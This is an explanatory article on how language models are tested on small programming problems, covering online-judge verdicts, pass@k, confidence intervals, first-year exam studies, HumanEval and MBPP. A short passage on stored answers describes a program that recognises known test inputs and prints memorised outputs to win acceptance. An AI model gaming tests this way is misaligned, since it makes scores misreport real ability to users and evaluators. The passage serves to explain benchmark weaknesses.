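# Small programming problems and online-judge tests for language models: what they measure and why success rates differ

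## From a programming problem to a success rate

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Much of that text is source code, so language models can write programs too. A common way to test how well they do this is to give them small programming problems. Each problem is a written task with a fixed specification that a single short program can solve, such as counting the vowels in a word or finding the cheapest route between two towns. A computer then runs the model's program on a set of inputs, called the test suite, and checks the outputs, so nobody has to read the code. The result is a success rate, and published rates range from under 10% to 100%.

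Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, which have improved a great deal since the early tests of 2021. But the rate also depends on which problems the testers chose, how many tries they allowed and how strictly they judged the answers. Following a single problem through a test shows where these choices come in.

### One problem, from statement to verdict

In *Missing Number*, an exercise on the judging site of BJTU, a university in Beijing, a program receives all the whole numbers from 1 to N except one, in any order, and has to print the missing one. N can be as large as 200,000, and the program has one second and 512 megabytes of memory. The problem statement includes a sample in which N is 5, the numbers are 2, 3, 1 and 5, and the answer is 4.

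The tester gives the model this statement as text, usually with a short instruction about which programming language to use. The model writes a reply, and a script extracts the code from it. A good reply needs only a few lines of code, which add up the numbers in the list and subtract the total from N(N+1)/2, the sum if nothing were missing. On the sample, that gives 15 − 11 = 4. If the script finds no code in the reply, the tester normally counts a failure, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) did in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* when they ran 16 models on recent problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode.

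The code then goes to an online judge, a website that compiles programs and runs them on hidden tests under time and memory limits. Some testers run the tests on their own machines instead, but the steps are much the same. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces such judges back to Stanford University in 1961, before the web existed, and divides their work into submission, assessment and scoring. During submission, the judge compiles the code and checks that it can run. During assessment, it runs the program on every test case and checks that the program finished without an error, stayed within its limits and produced output that obeys the rules of the problem. Scoring turns those results into a single outcome.

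That outcome is the verdict. The online judge Kattis lists eight verdicts in *How judging is done*, and four or five of them cover most of what happens to a model's programs. "Accepted" means that the program solved the problem "as far as we could tell". "Wrong Answer" means that it finished in time but printed something incorrect. A *Missing Number* program that only considers candidates up to N − 1 would get this verdict because it handles the sample correctly but fails when N is the missing number. "Run Time Error" means that the program crashed, for example because the programmer reserved room for 1,000 numbers and the test contained 200,000. "Time Limit Exceeded" and "Memory Limit Exceeded" mean that the program used more time or memory than allowed, and "Compile Error" means that the code never ran.

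A correct program can still get "Time Limit Exceeded" on *Missing Number*. If it searches the list for each number from 1 to N, it can take about 20 billion comparisons at N = 200,000, far more than a computer can do in a second. The same code would pass *Find the missing number* on another judge, SPOJ, because that problem caps N at 100, where the search takes about 5,000 comparisons.

The verdict on a failed program may not show everything wrong with it, so breakdowns of failures by type are only rough. Kattis runs the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first error, so a program with a Wrong Answer on the third test might also have been too slow on the fourth. Kattis also doesn't check the output of a program that ran out of time, which might have reached the right answer eventually or been stuck in an endless loop. *Judging Notes*, the rule sheet of a 2025 programming contest, describes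 a different system, which decides a verdict for each input but reports only one, with no guarantee as to which when a program fails in several ways. Both systems require success on every input for "Accepted".

### Where the problems come from, and what people do with them

Many problems began as course exercises. Petit's *Which is missing?* is a version of the missing-number task on Jutge, a teaching site for programming courses, with N up to 10,000 and several lists in each input. Students use exercises like this to practise something they have just covered in class, such as reading input, writing a loop or keeping a running total. They submit a program, read the verdict and try again, and they can draw on a lecture and ask a teacher for help. Some of the teaching systems in the survey by Wasik and colleagues also let instructors assign exercises and grade them automatically.

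Researchers wrote other problems to test models. The best-known set is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). It has 164 Python problems, each with the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The team at OpenAI wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large fraction of the public code site GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from a single contest site. HumanEval comes without a human score because people do not normally take it. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to simple software interview questions, and they expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to do better than their main model, which solved 28.8% of the set with one try per problem.

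Contest problems come with by far the most human data. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of university students get five hours for 8 to 13 problems, and the team that solves the most wins. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary school pupils compete individually. Websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder hold contests for anyone who registers. LeetCode also has a judge, though most people use it to prepare for job interviews. Contestants do not see the tests. They may resubmit after a rejection, but under ICPC-style rules each rejected try on a problem they later solve adds 20 minutes to their time. Programs must also run quickly, because organisers set the time limit with an efficient method in mind, and a correct but slow program can fail.

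Human programmers often fail even very easy problems. SPOJ's users made 65 submissions to its missing-number problem, according to SPOJ's *Find the missing number statistics & best solutions*. The judge accepted 27 of them. Of the rest, 15 gave wrong answers, 14 crashed and 9 did not compile. None timed out, as expected with N at most 100.

### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate is the share of problems for which the judge accepts a model's program, given a stated number of attempts. SPOJ's 42% (27 out of 65) is instead the share of accepted submissions to a single problem, which at least 23 people eventually solved.

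The number of attempts has to be in the definition because a language model can write a different program each time. It chooses each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the model Codex, printed eight programs it had written for is_prime, a HumanEval problem that asks whether a number is prime. Three were correct. One of the failures contained only a note to implement the function later. The other four treated 1 as a prime number, even though the problem statement gave that case as an example. So Codex had some probability of solving is_prime, rather than simply being able or unable to solve it, and a tester wants to estimate that probability.

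Pass@k is the probability that the judge accepts at least one of k programs that the model writes for a problem. Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019, in work on turning pseudocode into programs. They generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. This works, but it is noisy, since one lucky program can flip a problem from unsolved to solved. Chen and colleagues generated more programs than they needed, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100, and used them all. If c of the n programs pass, their estimate for the problem is

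pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no accepted program. The figure for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for *Missing Number* and the judge accepts three. For k = 1 the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to pick five programs out of ten, and 21 of them use only the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. (With 200 programs the numbers of groups become astronomically large, and Chen and colleagues supply a short script that multiplies the fraction out term by term. Here that is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083, the same as 21/252.)

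Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed pass rate gives a result that is too low on average. If three of ten programs pass, the estimated success probability p is 0.3, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.7^5, and pass@5 comes out as 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 0.832. This would be exactly right if the model's true probability were 0.3, but three out of ten is only an estimate, too low in some experiments and too high in others. These errors do not cancel. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so an underestimate of p lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it. If a model's true probability is 0.3 and the ten-program experiment is repeated many times, this method gives 0.760 on average, against a true value of 0.832.

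The long-run average of the formula with the C's is exactly 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.832. For any five of the ten programs chosen before looking at the verdicts, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7^5. The formula in effect takes all 252 possible choices of five and calculates the fraction that include a passing program, so it has the same average. A single estimate from ten programs, such as 0.917, may still be well off.

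This bias depends on n, so it can distort comparisons between models tested with different numbers of programs. For the same model with p = 0.3, the simple formula would average 0.796 with 20 programs per problem and 0.828 with 200. Testers do vary n. *PythonSaga* (2024) cites the StarCoder evaluation, which used 200 programs per problem for models the researchers could run themselves and 20 for models behind a paid interface. The simple formula would have favored the first group just because it had more programs per problem.

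The corrected formula assumes that the n programs are independent draws from the same model for the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against breaking this assumption by using n for the number of test cases and c for the number that a single program passes. If a program passes three of ten tests, the formula then gives a "pass@5" of 0.917, even though the program is wrong.

Two models with the same average success rate can have different pass@k scores. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving any problem on a test at each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second is still at 50%. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A judge can make that choice in an experiment,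 but a programmer who has no tests and receives 100 candidate programs still has to find the one that works. Raising k can increase a score considerably, so a success rate quoted without its k is hard to interpret.

### How far off a small test can be

A test contains only a sample of the possible problems, so its score depends partly on chance. Suppose that a model would solve 90% of all problems like those in HumanEval, and that it is tested on 164 of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, next to every score. For a success rate p on n problems, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), here √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) = 0.0234. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.6 percentage points, either way. The model will therefore usually score between 85% and 95%, and a difference of seven or eight problems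 from the expected number can be due to chance alone. The interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of problems, so narrowing it to one point either way would take about 3,500 problems.

The formula is least reliable for success rates near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples.) On a 164-problem test, an imperfect score above about 97.7% produces an interval that extends past 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100%. For 164 out of 164, the Wilson interval runs from 97.7%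 to 100%, which seems much more sensible than an interval of zero width.

Comparisons between two models are affected by the same noise. A tester can reduce it by comparing their results problem by problem, because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. Miller gives an invented example in which one model trails another by 3.1 points on HumanEval. Even with this method, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 point ahead, so the test does not show which model is better.

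Running the test several times and averaging the results reduces only one of two kinds of noise. A model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, and averaging reduces this variation. It does not reduce the noise that comes from the choice of problems, because every run uses the same ones. If the test happens to contain too many easy problems, the average success rate will be too high no matter how many runs it includes.

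Running each problem more than once reduces only the noise that comes from variation between runs. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. Compared with a single run, two runs per problem cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition helps less on actual problems. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 LeetCode problems five times under each of two prompts and submitted all 15,840 programs to LeetCode's official judge. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result all five times, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the model most affected.

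Those figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues note that pass@k studies commonly use 0.6 to 1.0, where runs differ more and repetition should help more. Still, their warning against the common shortcut of treating repeated runs as independent results applies quite generally. Treating the 495 verdicts from five runs on 99 problems this way gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for estimating how the model would do on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking could not be reliably told apart. For someone who cares only about those 99 problems, the choice of problems is not a source of error, and repeated runs do remove the noise that remains.

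### Slow programs, stored answers and partial credit

The definition of success rate leans entirely on the judge's verdict, and some programs show what that commits it to.

The naive *Missing Number* program is correct but too slow. Since the one-second limit is part of the problem statement, it seems fair to count this as a failure, as a contest would. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems, with a limit of three seconds per program, and reported results with and without counting timeouts as failures. With 1,000 tries per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems within the limit, and 7.9% when counting programs that failed no test but ran out of time on some. On the introductory problems the gap was smaller, 25.0% against 27.8%. A low score on harder problems may therefore mean that a model didn't find a correct method, or that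 it found one that was too slow. Time limits also add some randomness. About 7% of the runs in the LeetCode experiment ended in "Time Limit Exceeded", and Zhou and colleagues note that identical code can get different verdicts on different submissions.

If its author knew the judge's tests, a program could recognise each one and print a stored answer without computing anything. Judges limit the length of source code (SPOJ allows 50,000 bytes for its missing-number problem, the 2025 contest 256 kilobytes), so the program could not hold a full-length *Missing Number* test, which takes up more than a megabyte. But the first few numbers of a list are enough to identify it, and a table of those numbers and their answers fits into a few hundred bytes. The judge would accept this program, and it would count as a success by the definition, although it fails on every list outside the table. Contest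 judges guard against this by keeping their tests secret, but HumanEval's tests are public. If a model instead saw the well-known subtraction trick during training and writes it out from memory, its program is correct for every input, and the doubt is about what the success shows about the model.

ICPC judges treat a submission as right or wrong, while the IOI gives points for partial solutions. One problem on ORAC, an Australian training site for informatics contests, has five subtasks worth 15, 15, 15, 25 and 30 points, with 1, 1, 4, 14 and 49 test cases. Under the usual rule, a program earns the points for a subtask only if it passes every test in it, and a contestant's best submission counts. CSES, the Finnish site that *Missing Number* originally comes from, applies this rule in its contests. A correct but slow program that passes every test in the first four subtasks and none in the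 last would earn 70 points out of 100 while passing 20 of the 69 tests, or 29%, but it would score zero under pass/fail grading.

The share of tests passed can greatly overstate a program's success. A program that fails one test in each of the five subtasks passes 64 out of 69 tests, or 93%, but earns no points. The APPS paper reports this share next to the strict success rate because so few programs passed every test that the strict rate was very noisy. Chen and colleagues decided against using the share and kept to the strict rule, which fails a program that misses even one test.

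## Course exercises and exam questions

Programming teachers write many small problems and record how their students did on them. Researchers can therefore compare a model's mark on a first-year exam with the marks of everyone who sat it. HumanEval has no such student marks. An exam mark differs from a success rate because some questions carry more marks than others, a partly correct answer may earn some marks, and in some exams students can resubmit a failed program for a small penalty.

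Teachers also tend to write a question to check one idea, such as looping over a list or comparing strings, and they sometimes forbid shortcuts that would let a student avoid it. In one exam question discussed below, students must sort four numbers using only the functions min and max, with no lists, loops or if-statements. A program that calls Python's built-in sorting function gives the right answer but breaks the rules. Students usually also have material beyond the question itself, such as starter code or a data file.

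### Codex takes two first-year exams

In September 2021, a few weeks after OpenAI opened access to Codex, Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave it all 23 questions from two Python exams that first-year students had already taken. They published the results as *The Robots Are Coming* (2022). The questions ranged from adding up simulated dice rolls to listing, in sorted order, the dictionary keys that share the highest value. The researchers pasted in each question unchanged and ran Codex's program on the same tests used to mark the students. If the program failed, Codex could try again, up to ten times. If the only error in the output was trivial, such as a missing full stop, the researchers corrected it by hand and counted the correction as another attempt.

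Codex answered 10 of the 23 questions (43.5%) correctly on the first try. Because there were so few questions, the Wilson interval is wide, from 26% to 63%. The researchers then marked Codex with the same question weights and penalties for wrong submissions that they had used for the students. Their later article, *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, reports that Codex scored 15.7 out of 20 (78.5%) on the first exam and 19.5 out of 25 (78.0%) on the second. Its average over both exams ranked 17th when compared with those of the 71 students who took them in 2020.

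The same set of answers yields both 43.5% and 78%, and most of the gap comes from the retries. The penalties for retrying must have been light, since GPT-4 needed five extra submissions when it took the first exam two years later and still scored 99.5%.

Codex did badly on questions that banned a feature of the language, such as Python's split function for cutting a sentence into words, because it often used the feature anyway. It also struggled to print shapes made of text characters when it had to work out the exact layout from the examples. Codex wrote 50 programs for each of seven wordings of the Rainfall problem, a classic exercise in averaging a list of values. The 350 programs averaged close to 50%, and a common mistake was to ignore the case where the list holds no valid values.

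### The same exams in 2023

In July 2023 a working group repeated the experiment with newer models, using the original questions and tests (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023, *The Robots are Here*). The models were GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest; GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT; and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor. GPT-4 scored 99.5% and 94.4% on the two exams, and only three of the 71 students did better overall.

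The working group also printed the number of attempts for every question, so it is possible to count the successes in several ways:

| Model | Passed at once, as written | Passed at once, allowing a trivial correction | Passed within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 16 of 23 | 18 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 23 | 19 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-4 | 16 of 23 | 20 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

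On the strictest count, GPT-4 and Copilot tie and GPT-3.5 comes last. With ten attempts, GPT-3.5 matches GPT-4. Much of the difference comes from punctuation errors that a student would probably fix in seconds. GPT-3.5 would leave the final full stop off a printed sentence and fail tests that required an exact match.

All three models failed the last question of the second exam, which involved drawing bar charts out of text. Copilot also failed a question about printing the words in a sentence that start with a given letter. The question specified that the sentence would end with a full stop, but Copilot's programs left it attached to the last word. GPT-4 solved all seven versions of Rainfall, GPT-3.5 solved six and Copilot solved four. In one version, a day with negative rainfall counts as a day with zero rain, but GPT-3.5 and Copilot left such days out.

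### Rewording the question

In *Conversing with Copilot*, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2022) looked at what happens when a person steps in after Copilot fails. In July 2022, they pasted each of the 166 Python problems from CodeCheck, a public site for self-practice, into an editor with Copilot running. Copilot solved 79 (47.6%) from the original wording. For the other 87, the researchers looked at the failed tests and added comments to the problem description, without editing the code, until the program passed or they had nothing useful left to add. This solved another 53, for a total of 132 (79.5%).

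In one problem, a function receives a list of strings and a string s and must return the average length of the strings that contain s. Copilot counted the matching strings correctly but multiplied the count by the length of s and divided by the length of the whole list. The researchers added three lines of plain English telling it to count the strings that contain s, add up their lengths, and divide the total by the count. Copilot then wrote a working program.

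A student who can write those three lines has already solved most of the problem. The 79.5% is therefore a joint score for the model and an experienced teacher. Denny and colleagues found that additions resembling pseudocode worked best, which also suggests that the person supplied much of the solution. They did not rerun the original wording before changing it. Copilot can give a different answer each time, so some of the 53 successes may have come from a second try rather than from the new wording.

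Rewording left 34 problems unsolved. Of these, 15 involved one of six concepts that Copilot failed on wherever they came up, such as swapping the neighbours of a character in a string. The researchers attributed 11 other failures to the length of the text they had added. Of the remaining eight problems, four were ambiguous and four had descriptions that left out a case the program had to handle.

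### Why other courses gave other results

In some courses, models from 2021 and 2022 solved about half of the problems on the first try and about four fifths after some help. Tests on other courses soon found both higher and lower success rates, for several different reasons.

One reason success rates differ is the subject of the course. *More Than Meets the AI* (Feng et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 on 136 questions from a computer graphics course. GPT-4 had nearly topped the first-year exams, but here it solved 27.1% of the programming questions in one attempt and 53.6% in ten, according to the summary in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025). Many of the questions included pictures, which the researchers had to turn into text for GPT-4. Across all question types, it answered 60% of the questions without images and 32.2% of those with them.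 Some of the shortfall thus comes from the difficulty of getting the question into the model, though questions with pictures may also be harder in other ways.

There is less evidence about advanced courses than the number of studies suggests. Other researchers had used questions from a second programming course as a harder test. When Prather and colleagues asked experienced teachers to label those questions, the teachers judged 83.3% of them suitable for an introductory course.

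Missing material can greatly lower a score even when the problems are very easy. Prather and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on FalconCode, a collection of exercises from the United States Air Force Academy. It averaged 45.4% over 385 exercises. It did worse on programs of one to three lines (40.0%) than on programs of 10 to 50 lines (51.4%), and it scored zero on all nine large projects. The project instructions were in PDF files that the collection did not include. Many of the tiny exercises depended on starter code that was also missing, such as a list of animals that the student had to print. After the working group removed the exercises that had failed for such reasons, the average rose to 74.1%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the group only looked for faults in exercises that GPT-4 had failed, so any exercise where a faulty test accepted a wrong program would have stayed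 in.

The language of the exam is also a plausible cause, but its effect is hard to isolate. *ChatGPT as a Solver and Grader of Programming Exams written in Spanish* (Saborido-Fernández, Fernández-Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a real exam on programming in C and basic data structures that 90 students had taken in May 2023. The model scored 65% when given only the questions, and 51.5% when the prompt also gave it a role, an example and advice to take its time. The students averaged 57.55%, so changing the prompt alone moved the model from above the class average to below it. The course's professor marked both sets of answers without knowing which prompt had produced which.

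Nobody gave the model the same exam in English, so we can't tell how much Spanish affected its marks. The breakdown by question suggests that the type of question mattered more. On the three questions that were mainly coding, GPT-3.5 with the simple prompt earned 4 of 4.5 points, so an exam with only those questions would have given it 89%. On the other four it earned 2.5 of 5.5, with zero for a formal specification of a data type, which tested notation and required little programming.

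What counts as a right answer also depends on the marker. In a first-semester Java course at the University of Hamburg, tutors check each exercise in person. They check that the program works, follows the course's style and uses only ideas the students have met, and that the students can explain it. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, applied these rules to code from late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All the code was free of syntax errors and most of it worked, but most of it also broke the formatting rules, and some used a Java keyword that the course introduced later. Rahe and Maalej concluded that a student could not pass the course on the models' answers alone, but could probably pass with the same answers from GPT-4 if the course accepted homework remotely.

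A teacher who sets out to defeat a model can push its success rate very low without making the problem longer or using unfamiliar ideas. Rahe and Maalej did this for an experiment with 37 students. The students had to write a short method that made the program crash inside the class Dog by triggering a flaw there. Passing an empty value, the usual way to cause this kind of crash, did not work, so a solver had to trace the code step by step. The students could consult a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and 8.8% of the 80 solutions it produced for this problem were correct. Of the students, 62.2% completed the entire exercise, including a second part in which they repaired the flaw.

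### When beginners write the description

In all these tests a teacher wrote the problem, but beginners who program with a model often have to describe what they want in their own words. Babe and colleagues built *StudentEval* (2023) to test models on such descriptions. It contains 1,749 descriptions that students wrote for 48 programming problems, at least 14 per problem, along with tests written by experts.

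For each description, a model writes a program, and tests check whether it works. The problems are easy, and models readily solve them from an expert's description, but they often fail with the students' descriptions. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't program the task. It reflects both how well the model copes with a description that may be vague, incomplete or oddly phrased and how good the descriptions are. If a student forgets to mention what should happen with an empty list, a program that handles it wrongly may still follow a reasonable reading of the request.

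The researchers split the descriptions into four groups, according to whether they came from a student's first or last attempt and whether that attempt succeeded. They ran five models on these groups and found that the scores separated the models better than HumanEval did. That makes sense if most of the models can already do the underlying tasks and differ more in how they handle unclear requests. The grouping also makes the test somewhat lopsided, because whether a description succeeded when the student originally tried it depends partly on the model the student was using.

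Even descriptions that succeeded led models to write several programs that behaved differently. According to *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025), this randomness can mislead students about how good their prompts are. If a description works one time in three, about a third of the students who write something like it will see their program pass at once and have no reason to improve the description, while the rest may keep changing descriptions that were no worse.

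### Where current models stand

Most of the published evidence on course material is old for this field. *A systematic review of research on large language models for computer programming* (Zhu, Xu and Ericson, 2025) covers the 42 studies from 2023 to March 2024 that met its criteria, and the models in those studies have since been replaced several times. Of these studies, 34 used ChatGPT, 20 used Python and 16 were about how well the tools performed.

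In a much more recent comparison from Peking University, *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), ten models took the same eight-problem final exam that 120 students took in a data structures and algorithms course in spring 2026. The models submitted their programs to the same online judge as the students and could make a limited number of repairs after a rejection.

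| Problem, from easiest to hardest by the teacher's plan | Models that solved it | Students who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 of 10 | 95.8% |
| Basic | 10 of 10 | 88.3% |
| Medium | 10 of 10 | 79.2% |
| Medium | 10 of 10 | 83.3% |
| Harder | 10 of 10 | 25.0% |
| Medium-hard | 9 of 10 | 5.0% |
| Hard | 9 of 10 | 1.7% |
| Extremely hard | 1 of 10 | 0.0% |

The models solved 6.9 of the eight problems on average, and the students 3.8. ChatGPT was the only model or student to solve all eight. Of the other nine models, eight solved seven problems and one solved five, missing both the medium-hard and the hard problem. Only two students solved the problem labelled hard, and no student could reach seven without it, so at most two of the 120 students did as well as a typical model.

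All ten models solved five of the eight problems, so those five did not distinguish between the models. The models needed few repairs there, passing four of the problems at the first attempt and the fifth after 1.2 attempts on average. ChatGPT needed three attempts on the extremely hard problem.

Eight problems are a small sample, and the paper names only one of the ten models, ChatGPT. Still, the change since 2021 is large. Codex failed more than half of a set of first-year questions on its first try. Five years later, nine of ten models passed nearly everything in the final exam of a harder course, where at least three quarters of the students failed half of the problems.

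Model size still matters a good deal. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) used exams from Tel Aviv University that test theory with closed and multiple-choice questions. Two small models from 2024, Mathstral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, got 22% and 28% of the closed questions right, well below the larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The small models have about seven and eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), few enough to run on a good home computer.

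### What a place in the class shows

The rankings are easiest to interpret as evidence about the exam, because this requires no assumptions about what GPT-4 understands. If GPT-4 ranks fourth in a class of 71, a student who handed in its answers would get a top grade, so the teacher can no longer treat unsupervised work as evidence of what students have learned.

It is much harder to argue that Codex, in 17th place, could program about as well as the student ranked next to it. An exam covers a small part of a course, and teachers rely on it because students who can do that part can usually do much of the rest. A student who writes a correct recursive function (one that calls itself) can normally recognise a bad one too. The Spanish exam gives reason to doubt that this is true of models. GPT-3.5 earned full marks for writing a recursive function in C, but when Saborido-Fernández and colleagues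 had it mark students' answers to the same question, its marks were far from the professor's. It gave all five exams it marked more than 84% overall, including one that the professor had given 38%.

The conditions also differ. Codex had up to ten attempts at each question and no time limit, and a researcher added missing full stops. Each failed attempt leaves students in an exam less time for the next question. Yan and colleagues suggest that this, along with nerves and limited practice at debugging, explains part of the gap on their harder problems. If so, some of the students who failed those problems could have solved them with another hour. The comparison shows who would score higher in an exam, but not necessarily who knows more.

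A rank also depends on who else is in the class. Puryear and Sprint reported in 2022, as summarised by Delphino, that Copilot scored 84% on the assignments of a data science course, which was below the average student's mark, while GPT-3.5 scored above the average student on the Spanish exam with only 65%. Ranks also show little of a model's improvement near the top. GPT-4 scored about 19 percentage points more than Codex on the two Python exams, but further improvement could raise its rank by at most three places. ChatGPT already came first in the Peking exam, so a better model would get the same rank.

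Models and students tend to find the same problems hard. In the Peking exam, the rank correlation between the share of models and the share of students who solved each problem was 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. Yan and colleagues also had a model labelled GPT-5.6 Sol rate the difficulty of 79 exam problems from 11 classes without solving them. Its ratings tracked the students' results about as closely, at −0.87 (negative because harder problems have lower pass rates). On 106 problems from an introductory course, the correlation was weaker, at −0.55. Pass rates can differ widely even when the order is similar, as with the problem that the teacher had labelled "harder", which every model solved but only a quarter of the students did. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend using models to compare the difficulty of problems, but advise against using them to predict how many students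 will pass.

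## Short function-writing problems: HumanEval and MBPP

OpenAI's HumanEval and Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), the two best-known sets of short programming problems, came out within weeks of each other in 2021. In each problem, the model writes one short Python function. The problems need no starter code, data files or course notes, so missing material can't lower a model's score as it did on the Air Force Academy exercises.

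### One HumanEval problem

A HumanEval problem describes a function in a docstring, the note under the first line of a Python function that explains what it does. The model writes the code that follows. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the function takes a list of whole numbers and must return "the sum of all of the odd elements that are in even positions". The docstring includes three examples, one of which shows that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12.

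The solver has to apply two separate conditions, one on a number's value and one on its position in the list. Python counts positions from 0, so 5 and 7 are in the even positions here. Someone who counted from 1 would look at 8 and 1 and return 1, which doesn't match the example. The program is a single line that adds up the numbers meeting both conditions. Codex solved the problem about one time in six. It succeeded nine times in ten at writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and one time in 200 at writing one that undoes a simple scrambling of a text.

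The problem does not require the solver to interpret a vague request, read a file, choose a data structure, make the program fast or fit new code into an existing program. No HumanEval problem involves organising a long program. The reference solutions average 54 tokens, the pieces of words and symbols that models read and write, and the longest has 240 (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024, *The Fault in our Stars*).

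Chen and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model's code works. Many earlier tests had instead used a similarity score called BLEU to compare a program's text with a reference solution. But two correct programs can look very different, and a wrong one can differ from the reference by a single symbol. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than its correct ones.

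They also tested how Codex handled longer descriptions, using artificial problems that chained together simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase". Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. A person who can carry out two such steps can normally carry out five, so Codex's failures were probably due largely to difficulty keeping track of instructions.

### How MBPP differs

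MBPP has 974 problems, about six times as many as HumanEval, and most are simpler. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) reports that crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote them, supplying a short description, a working function and three tests for each problem. The workers could use the internet, so not every problem was new. Half of the solutions have five lines or fewer. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical, 43 involved lists and 19 involved strings of text, with some counted more than once.

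Austin and colleagues wanted plain, literal problem descriptions that would test more directly how well models understand and write code. They suspected that models did badly on contest problems partly because contest authors hide the method behind the wording.

The descriptions are sometimes too short, so the model also sees the three tests. One problem asks for "the smallest missing element in a sorted array", but the function receives two extra numbers that the description doesn't mention. Only the tests show that these are the first and last positions in the list. A model could pass the tests by writing a program that returns the three expected answers, but Austin and colleagues found that programs usually worked on other inputs too.

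Other problems were ambiguous even with the tests, such as one about counting "the number of squares in a rectangle". The Google team therefore checked and edited some of the problems by hand, producing a cleaner set of 426. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the editing raised the same model's success rate from 63% to 79%.

The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the test problems without any training on MBPP problems. Extra training on 374 other MBPP problems raised scores by about 10 points at most model sizes. Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 80 programs passed, so the 59.6% is not directly comparable to Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval, which is for one program per problem. The closest figure for Codex is its pass@100 of 72.3%, and that is on different problems.

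### Why so many researchers use them

Both tests take little computation to run. A full set of HumanEval answers as long as the reference solutions is about 9,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. A computer checks the answers, and the result is a single score that is easy to compare across models. By 2024 a public leaderboard listed HumanEval scores for more than 120 models, according to Siddiq and colleagues. Other researchers had translated the problems, and the MXEval collection offers HumanEval in 12 programming languages and MBPP in 13.

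### From 28.8% to saturation

OpenAI has reported HumanEval scores for many of its models, so its figures give a fairly consistent history. The 2023 scores below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are OpenAI's, as listed in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). The later scores come from *simple evals*, OpenAI's public table of test results.

| Year | Model | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
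| 2021 | Codex | 28.8% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 48.1% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 67% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 83.7% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 91.0% |
| 2025 | o3-mini, high effort | 97.6% |
| 2025 | o4-mini, high effort | 99.3% |
| 2025 | o3, high effort | 88.4% |

The size of each step is approximate because testers use different prompts and model versions. The survey lists GPT-4 at 82%, for example, while *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports 88.4%. That score falls to 76.2% on HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests. Training on similar problems also raises scores. Codex's score rose from 28.8% to 37.7% after Chen and colleagues gave it extra training on short standalone functions.

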